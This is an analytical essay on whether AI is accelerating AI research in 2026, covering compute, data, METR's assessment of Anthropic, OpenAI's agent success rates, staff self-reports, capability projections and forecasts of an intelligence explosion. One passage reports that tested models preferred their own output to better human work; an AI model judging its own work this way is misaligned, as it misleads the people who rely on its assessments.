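In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence that frontier progress depends less on huge training runs than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent capability gains. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This count includes the later stages of training, as LessWrong user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter there pointed out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

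Kaplan also compared models' capability with their pretraining loss. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards success. A report by the Chinese news site IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with capability on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

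| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o because of better pretraining. The reasoning model o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher than it, mainly because of reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence against the claim that each advance needs a much larger pretraining run. But progress could still depend on scale if reasoning training is worthwhile only for models above a certain size and companies have been benefiting from it since their models passed that size.

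Pretraining is also still improving. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The loss curve alone doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from algorithms, data or compute.

Even a modest final training run can depend on a great many experiments. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Of that, $6.5 billion (73 per cent) went on training, research, free users and other uses that bring in no revenue. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours if each chip performed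 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and would cost about $175 million at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour. Ten such runs would use little more than a quarter of the $6.5 billion. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the rest paid for experiments.

The same distinction affects how to read Anthropic's recent acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. But a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) allows for this and puts AI's share below 50 per cent. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour alone makes research 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour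 and compute makes it twice as fast, so overlooking the extra chips would give AI too much credit.

None of this shows that compute is about to stop progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no major obstacle in compute, data or algorithms for the next 12 months, though with little confidence. But that forecast concerns a company that is still adding chips.

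### When data runs short

More chips do not help a model learn something for which there is no data. People have written a limited amount of text, and skilled workers have never written down much of what they know. The Epoch AI essay argues that better data may explain most of the recent gains in software. Companies filter web pages, choose the mixture of texts more carefully and pay specialists for examples. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

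They also use synthetic data, which AI models generate. In its simplest form, distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities using about 3 per cent of the original training compute. But distillation requires a stronger model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* treats training on a rival's output mainly as a way to catch up, since it cannot by itself take a company past the frontier.

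On a checkable task, such as proving a theorem or writing code, a model can learn from its own successes. It makes many attempts, a program checks them, and developers train the model on those that pass. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts, on average, has a 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 500, and a reliable checker will find that success. The checker provides new information, so the model can become better than its teachers.

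The method deteriorates quickly when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attempts are correct, and the checker accepts all of them but also 2 per cent of the wrong ones. It then passes 198 wrong answers, so about two-thirds of the new training data would be wrong, and the model would learn to produce the kinds of wrong answer that the checker accepts. In fields such as medicine or management there may be no quick check. A program can confirm that a drug molecule is chemically valid, for instance, but not that it will help patients.

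AI research falls between these extremes. A program can measure whether a new training method works, but only after someone has used compute to try it. A model that practises research judgement in this way needs many completed experiments, so its supply of training data depends on how many chips are available. For smaller improvements, such as making a program run faster, each check takes little compute, so the model can practise almost without limit.

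A model with better sample efficiency learns more from each example, so it would need less data and, because it would train on fewer examples, less compute. Suppose a laboratory produces 200 results a month and a model needs 20,000 to learn to predict the next one well. Collecting the data would take more than eight years. With ten times the sample efficiency, it would take ten months. Models could also learn an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of experience, as people do. Better sample efficiency would therefore weaken the data bottleneck in exactly the fields where synthetic data works badly. Some of the bottleneck would remain, because even a perfect learner cannot answer a question using old results that have no bearing on it.

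### Experiments that would narrow the range

The most direct test would extend Trammell's proposed experiment with growing teams of AI agents by also randomising their compute. Researchers would give many comparable teams the same problem, randomly vary the number of agents and chips each team has, and measure how much each solution improves a larger model that the teams had not used. The number of agents has to vary widely. With ten times the labour, the predicted speed-up is 2.8 if ρ = −0.2 and 3.2 if ρ = 0, and ordinary variation between teams could hide that difference. With 1,000 times the labour, the predicted speed-ups are 10 and 32.

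Varying both inputs would also distinguish between two explanations for why OpenAI's researchers ran only modestly more experiments despite using far more AI. If extra agents stop helping but start again once the team gets more chips, a shortage of compute was holding them back. If more chips make no difference, the agents are probably duplicating each other's work or waiting for each other's results.

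To test whether innovations depend on scale, researchers could try 50 ideas in small models, write down which they expect to succeed in models 1,000 times larger, and then try all 50 at that size. They would need to retest even the ideas that failed, because an innovation that works only at scale would fail in a small model. To separate the effects of data and algorithms, they could train models of several sizes with each of the four combinations of old or new algorithms and old or new data. If the new data brings most of the gain at every size, even with old algorithms, AI might make fast progress by producing better data on existing chips.

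The main obstacle is cost, because a test at the frontier requires a frontier training run. Gundlach and colleagues kept their models small mainly because they lacked compute. The companies that could afford more compute also have the records that Whitfill and Wu lacked, which forced them to rely on an assumption. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly publish how they allocate compute. We could estimate σ much better with several years of such figures, if they separated experiments from final training runs. Pauses could also help. Világgazdaság reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. That is too short to reveal much, but if a company stopped enlarging its training runs for a year and its models kept improving at the same pace, the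 size of the runs could not have been the main bottleneck.

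## Judging how much research AI does inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, outside researchers got some of the company records they had lacked. Anthropic let METR study its internal data, and OpenAI published figures on the tasks its agents complete and on how well its models predict text. The measured speed-up from AI ranges from about 1.2-fold to 12-fold. Much of that range comes from measuring different things, such as how fast the models improve or how productive the staff feel.

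### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports what its evaluators found while studying Anthropic from the inside from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their combined hours equalled about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about 15 interviews and read internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

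Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

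That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out, it covers only the error in each model's score, and the estimate also depends on choices about the analysis:

| Analysis | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, including new unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without those models | 1.7 |
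| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's range under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |

METR says the 1.4 may arise because the main analysis understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Most of the alternative assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone can't rule out a small speed-up.

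METR settled on about two partly because of evidence it could not publish. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

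METR's conclusion therefore counts as the opinion of a well-informed witness. In its favour, METR kept control of its conclusions, and it had thought beforehand that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because of diminishing returns and because progress depends on compute. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict of interest had reviewed the person's work.

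The access also exposed a gap between what Anthropic knew and what it published. Its public risk report in August said that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports, concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

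### Other explanations for the doubling

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration but stresses that this figure is very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagree about the share. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Judging by the timing, one such cause may be that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, the user nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores on the ordinary ECI also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's scores showed no similar acceleration until late 2025,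 so each company has doubled its pace once.

This is a serious alternative, because one cause would explain both breaks. If the cause was a one-off gain from a new training method, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at about the new rate, whereas a growing contribution from AI should keep raising the rate. If Anthropic's pace reached three or four times the old one in 2027 without a matching surge in staff and chips, nostalgebraist's explanation would no longer be enough.

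The scores may instead have jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could still believe this, but he thinks the unreleased models rule it out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. If that is right, the lasting acceleration is real but smaller than METR's main estimate.

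### Why a doubled pace is not self-sustaining

Anthropic was adding resources throughout, so the doubling doesn't show whether progress would keep speeding up without those additions. The figure of 1.9 compares the slopes of two straight lines, so it shows that progress became faster but not that it keeps getting faster. METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen again recently.

A rough calculation shows what a doubling implies about the feedback loop. With a loop of strength f, progress settles at 1/(1 − f) times the pace that people and chips would achieve alone. Let v be the measured speed-up and a the share of the acceleration that comes from AI. Without AI, the pace would have been v − a(v − 1), and rearranging gives:

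f = a(v − 1)/v

| Measured speed-up (v) | Half of it from AI | 80% from AI | All of it from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 1.9 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

METR's central figures give a strength of about 0.4, well short of the 1 that a self-sustaining loop needs. But the formula assumes that the loop has settled. If AI's contribution grew sharply in recent months, the scores don't yet reflect its full effect, and the table understates the strength.

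Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how much research each better model adds. Suppose Anthropic stopped hiring and buying chips while running at twice its old pace, and that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency made further progress twice as hard. If each better model multiplied research output by 1.5, the pace would fall to 1.5 times the old one after one doubling, 1.1 times after two and 0.8 times after three. If each multiplied it by 2.5, the pace would climb to 2.5, 3.1 and 3.9 times the old one. The threshold between these two cases is about 15 per cent more research per ECI point, and nothing METR could publish shows which side of it Anthropic is on.

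METR's tentative forecast of 12 months without a major bottleneck doesn't settle the question, because METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information. Even if the forecast is right, a company could keep progressing without accelerating. METR found that AI still helped mostly by assisting people and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" in that direction.

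### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

OpenAI's records show more directly which research tasks AI can do. In September, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reports success rates for tasks that OpenAI's researchers had actually given to agents.

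| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March | Finished without help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An AI intern that can sometimes complete a job lasting several days still fails at more than half of the jobs lasting an afternoon, so "can carry out" is a much weaker claim than "reliably carries out". Success also varies widely with the kind of work. Agents completed 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. It also notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct.

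How much time the agents save depends on how long it takes to find those mistakes. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person redoes the whole task whenever the agent fails.

| Agent's success rate | Average human time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 |
| 25% | 2.75 hours | 1.1 |

If checking took a full hour, an agent with a 25 per cent success rate would waste more time than it saved. Failed attempts can still contain useful work, and one person can supervise several agents, so the actual time saved may be greater. By October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once.

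In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's time horizons implied. His argument is sound about AI's present ability, because a benchmark task needs a clear goal and an automatic score, and much real work has neither.

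The records are a less reliable guide to the rate of improvement, because researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed as the models got better. For example, suppose agents succeed at 50 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones, and 80 per cent of their tasks are easy. Their overall success rate is 42 per cent. If both rates then rise by 20 percentage points but only 30 per cent of the new tasks are easy, the overall rate is still 42 per cent. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this effect, but a three-hour task in October may be harder than a three-hour task in March. OpenAI could avoid the problem by giving every new model the same set of real tasks.

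So far, OpenAI's much heavier use of agents has coincided with only slightly faster growth in capability. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts agent work per researcher at 5.7 eight-hour days a day, up from half a day. The median researcher used about $2,400 of AI a day in October. Yet on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 per cent more than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the whole frontier since late 2024. These growth rates show no sign of a doubling like Anthropic's, but they cover different periods and models, and research done this autumn may not affect a finished model for months.

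### The fall in pretraining loss

A different measure of OpenAI's progress does show a sharp acceleration. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91, which means that it was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between about 2.5 equally likely ones. The model that began producing OpenAI's major mathematical results had a loss of 0.76, which is equivalent to choosing between about 2.1.

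Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to 13 of these models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, hence the sevenfold acceleration. Pachocki attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains why old investments might have paid off so suddenly. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its problems and then applied all its delayed improvements to many more chips, the loss would drop steeply even without help from AI. This is consistent with the long-run average: from GPT-4 in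 March 2023 to the model at 0.76 in autumn 2026, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, roughly double the earlier slope. If this explanation is right, the fall should slow during 2027 as the backlog runs out.

The measure itself may also have changed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. He also says that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The tokenization change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could distort comparisons with older models but would not explain a break in 2026.

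Loss also doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, and it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. So the sevenfold acceleration doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast, nor did the earlier flat stretch mean that they had stopped improving.

### How self-reports mislead

The largest figures come from asking people how much AI helps them. METR tested such impressions in 2025 with a randomised trial of 16 experienced open-source programmers, who worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with AI.

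Models have improved a great deal since then, and in February 2026 METR reported that programmers from the first trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, though the uncertainty ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Many had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the new trial probably missed some of the work where AI helps most. The first trial is therefore out of date as an estimate of how useful AI is, but it is still good evidence that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

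Anthropic's staff were much more enthusiastic. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October 2026. That was twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier, more formal survey at Anthropic in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

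The meaning of "12 times as productive" is also unclear. Redwood Research suggests a strict test for such claims. Staff who say AI makes them four times as productive should be equally happy to keep AI or to give it up and do all their work four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Few people answering a quick poll have that in mind. They may be thinking of the tasks they now give to AI, some of which they would never have attempted without it.

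Greenblatt's formula for converting labour into progress lets us compare the poll with METR's estimate. If all research labour really became 12 times as productive, Anthropic's overall progress would be almost three times as fast, at the top of METR's range. METR's central estimate, with 80 per cent of the acceleration coming from AI, corresponds to labour becoming only about four times as productive.

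OpenAI asked a better question, one that had staff weigh AI against something whose value they know. It asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or 30 per cent of its compute. If the remaining 60 per cent of the team with agents are worth as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would make research about 1.3 times as fast, while the answer about compute implies 1.2 times. These answers are still opinions, and people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues.

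Counts of output have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day as before, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, reasons that if engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, even instantaneous coding would only double their output. An eightfold rise means that the other work did not limit the amount of code so rigidly. But the extra code may be less valuable, for instance if engineers test many more ideas in code and find good ones about as often as before.

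### Choosing what to try

All these figures are most informative about well-defined work. Research also requires judgement about which questions to ask, when to abandon an approach and which results matter. OpenAI's staff still think they are better at this than AI. Staff working on safety and on the later stages of training said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining specialists had developed some solutions with AI, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas.

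Tests by outsiders found similar weaknesses. In "shadow evaluations" run by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, researchers judged agent-written papers on the subjects of their own original work, and rejected them. These researchers know their subjects best, but they may also prefer their own approach. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a serious defect in a system that has to judge its own research. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of Epoch's standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on the ECI, so a high ECI score does not guarantee good research.

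Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, thinks AI can learn to do research by practising, as it has learned mathematics. Pachocki also cites mathematics as a precedent. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when a better-pretrained model suddenly began to solve important ones. He thinks a similarly sudden series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, because researchers in the field have often overlooked simple ideas for years. Pretraining also has a clear goal, lowering the loss, so an AI working on it has less need to decide which questions are worth asking.

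The comparison is weakest on what it takes to check an idea, and Pachocki acknowledges that his field relies more on experiments than mathematics does. Suppose a researcher takes one day to program an idea, and testing it then uses the team's chips for another day. If one in five of the researcher's ideas works, each success takes ten days on average. With an AI that programs instantly, it takes five. If the AI also chooses the ideas but only one in 20 works, each success takes 20 days, twice as long as without AI.

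This could explain why AI helps so much as an assistant while contributing little on its own. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. When tests need little time and compute, poor judgement matters less, because AI can make up for it by trying everything. Patel's argument is strong for that kind of research. But if testing an idea needs a large training run, AI would have to choose which ideas to test nearly as well as people do.

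One of OpenAI's pretraining specialists thinks he still has a better sense than AI models of which ideas deserve attention, but he is not at all sure that this will last. Companies could find out by having researchers and each new model rank the same proposed experiments before anyone runs them, then comparing how many of each side's top choices succeed.

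## Projecting how capable AI becomes without an intelligence explosion

Even if AI never gets good enough at choosing experiments to sustain its own progress, it would still become very powerful within a few years, as long as companies keep adding chips, data and staff. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a straight line, by about 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year.

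### Extending the straight line

By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, every five points double the time horizon, so 14 points multiply it by 2^(14/5), or about seven. A convenient starting point is Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of which METR tested in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR put its horizon at 50 per cent success at 16 hours or more, with a 95 per cent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. After t years of steady progress, the horizon in hours is then:

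horizon = 16 × 2^(14t/5)

| Assumptions | March 2027 | March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year, starting from 16 hours | 110 hours | 780 hours |
| The same, starting from 8.5 hours | 59 hours | 410 hours |
| The same, starting from 55 hours | 380 hours | 2,700 hours |
| 6 points a year, starting from 16 hours | 37 hours | 84 hours |
| 28 points a year, starting from 16 hours | 780 hours | 38,000 hours |
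| 14 points a year at 80% success, starting from 3 hours | 21 hours | 150 hours |

If the trend held steady, AI in March 2028 would complete half of the well-specified tasks that take a person about four and a half months. If the pace doubled, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic, AI would reach that level a year earlier.

The projection assumes companies can keep expanding. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, which would mean about 11 times as many chips after two years. They warn that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit this expansion.

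The projection also assumes that every five-point rise in the ECI will keep doubling the horizon. Epoch AI observed that relationship when it launched the index, but warns that other quantities need not rise in step with the ECI. If a doubling took six points, the horizon in March 2028 would be about 400 hours. METR's records offer some reassurance. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, slightly shorter than the rule implies.

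Horizons of hundreds of hours are also far beyond what METR could measure in the spring. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the longest task in METR's benchmark at 30 hours. Todd writes that many people expect horizons to grow even faster from here, because a model that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should manage several months too. One of his readers objected that being able to deliver a feature in a few weeks doesn't make a junior programmer ready to run a project lasting years.

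The weakest assumption is that benchmark tasks resemble real work. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long. If the real horizon also grew sevenfold a year, a 33-fold gap would mean a 22-month delay, and OpenAI's agents would reach about 13 hours by October 2028. But Naam measured much slower recent growth.

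### Narrow and broad capability

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

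Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found a similar divide in April. Epoch fitted eight curves to each of four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. One was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. On three measures, the best overall fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Those three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming. The fourth, a set of machine-learning puzzles that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

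Cunningham and colleagues build this divide into their model. A narrow capability helps to improve algorithms, and a broad capability produces value in the wider economy. Only the narrow one feeds back into AI research, so a self-sustaining acceleration could happen there while everything else lagged. The link between the two is:

growth of broad capability = growth of algorithmic efficiency × pass-through

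Pass-through is the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1 per cent gain in efficiency. Suppose efficiency starts growing 20 per cent faster, but pass-through falls by 30 per cent because other fields lack data to learn from. Broad capability then grows at 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 times its old rate, so it slows even though AI research has sped up. Cunningham and colleagues think the real boundary probably lies between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are not, and that progress could eventually spread from the first group to the second.

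Naam expects AI to improve first at tasks whose answers can be checked, because a model can train on them almost without limit. Formal mathematics is the clearest case, since a proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann had proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is:

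ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis states that, apart from the negative even numbers, every s at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average pattern. The hypothesis implies that the logarithmic integral, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x, is wrong by less than √x × log x/(8π) once x is above about 2,700. When x is a trillion, the error is at most 1.1 million out of nearly 38 billion primes. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalised version for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

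The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. To trust the result, people only have to confirm that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed the shorter version with his own computer checks.

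Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude also did not come up with the question, which was 167 years old. The proof is therefore excellent evidence that AI can carry out mathematics at the highest level, but weaker evidence that it can choose its own direction.

All of this required only a strong model, plenty of computing time and a reliable checker, not an intelligence explosion. Claude did not have to become more capable while it worked, and no step had to wait for laboratory work. AI had surely helped Anthropic build the model, but it could have done so even if the feedback loop were far too weak to sustain itself. AI had also been improving quickly at mathematics for some time, and had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and hundreds of lesser problems by October.

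### What copies and speed add

A company that has trained one capable model can run as many copies as its chips allow. Todd estimates that an H100, a common AI chip that rents for about $2 an hour, can do the work of about ten people with the abilities of GPT-5. That is 20 cents per worker-hour, compared with about $50 for a typical American office worker. Todd estimates that all the world's chips together could do the work of about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities.

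Speed adds to this. At ten times human pace, a 780-hour task takes 78 hours, a little over three days. If each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding and failures are independent, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of four copies succeeds. The company can find the good result immediately if it has a reliable checker. Otherwise, somebody has to work out which of four plausible reports is right, and copies of one model may well all make the same mistake.

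Copying therefore adds most power in fields where ability is already rising fastest. Extra agents soon add little on a single hard problem, as Naam's evidence on large teams showed, but they are more useful when there are thousands of separate problems to work on. For example, a company could search every widely used program for security flaws at once, even if no copy was better at it than a good human specialist.

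### How forecasts compared with events

Nearly everyone who made numerical forecasts underestimated this pace of progress. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
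| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90bn by the end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | about 2054 | September 2026 |

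The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic; what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Forecasts of economic effects were more accurate than forecasts of AI's abilities. Most people expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

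These misses don't show that an explosion has begun. Todd attributes his own mainly to two mistakes. He expected progress to slow towards its pre-2024 trend, and he misread benchmark curves, on which a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20. Both mistakes would have led to wrong forecasts even if progress had held steady at 14 points a year, though he says he also gave too little weight to further acceleration. The misses also aren't independent, because one wrong trend distorts every forecast that relies on it.

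The record does weaken the authority of forecasters who think an explosion very unlikely. If superforecasters could not foresee ordinary progress, their low probability for a sudden acceleration is poor evidence against one.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* was more accurate than most forecasts. In one co-author's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. Coding agents then set off an intelligence explosion, and AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, AI would pass the human level between autumn 2027 and mid-2028. But so far events have tested only the gradual part of the scenario, and its accuracy there is little evidence of whether the explosion will follow.

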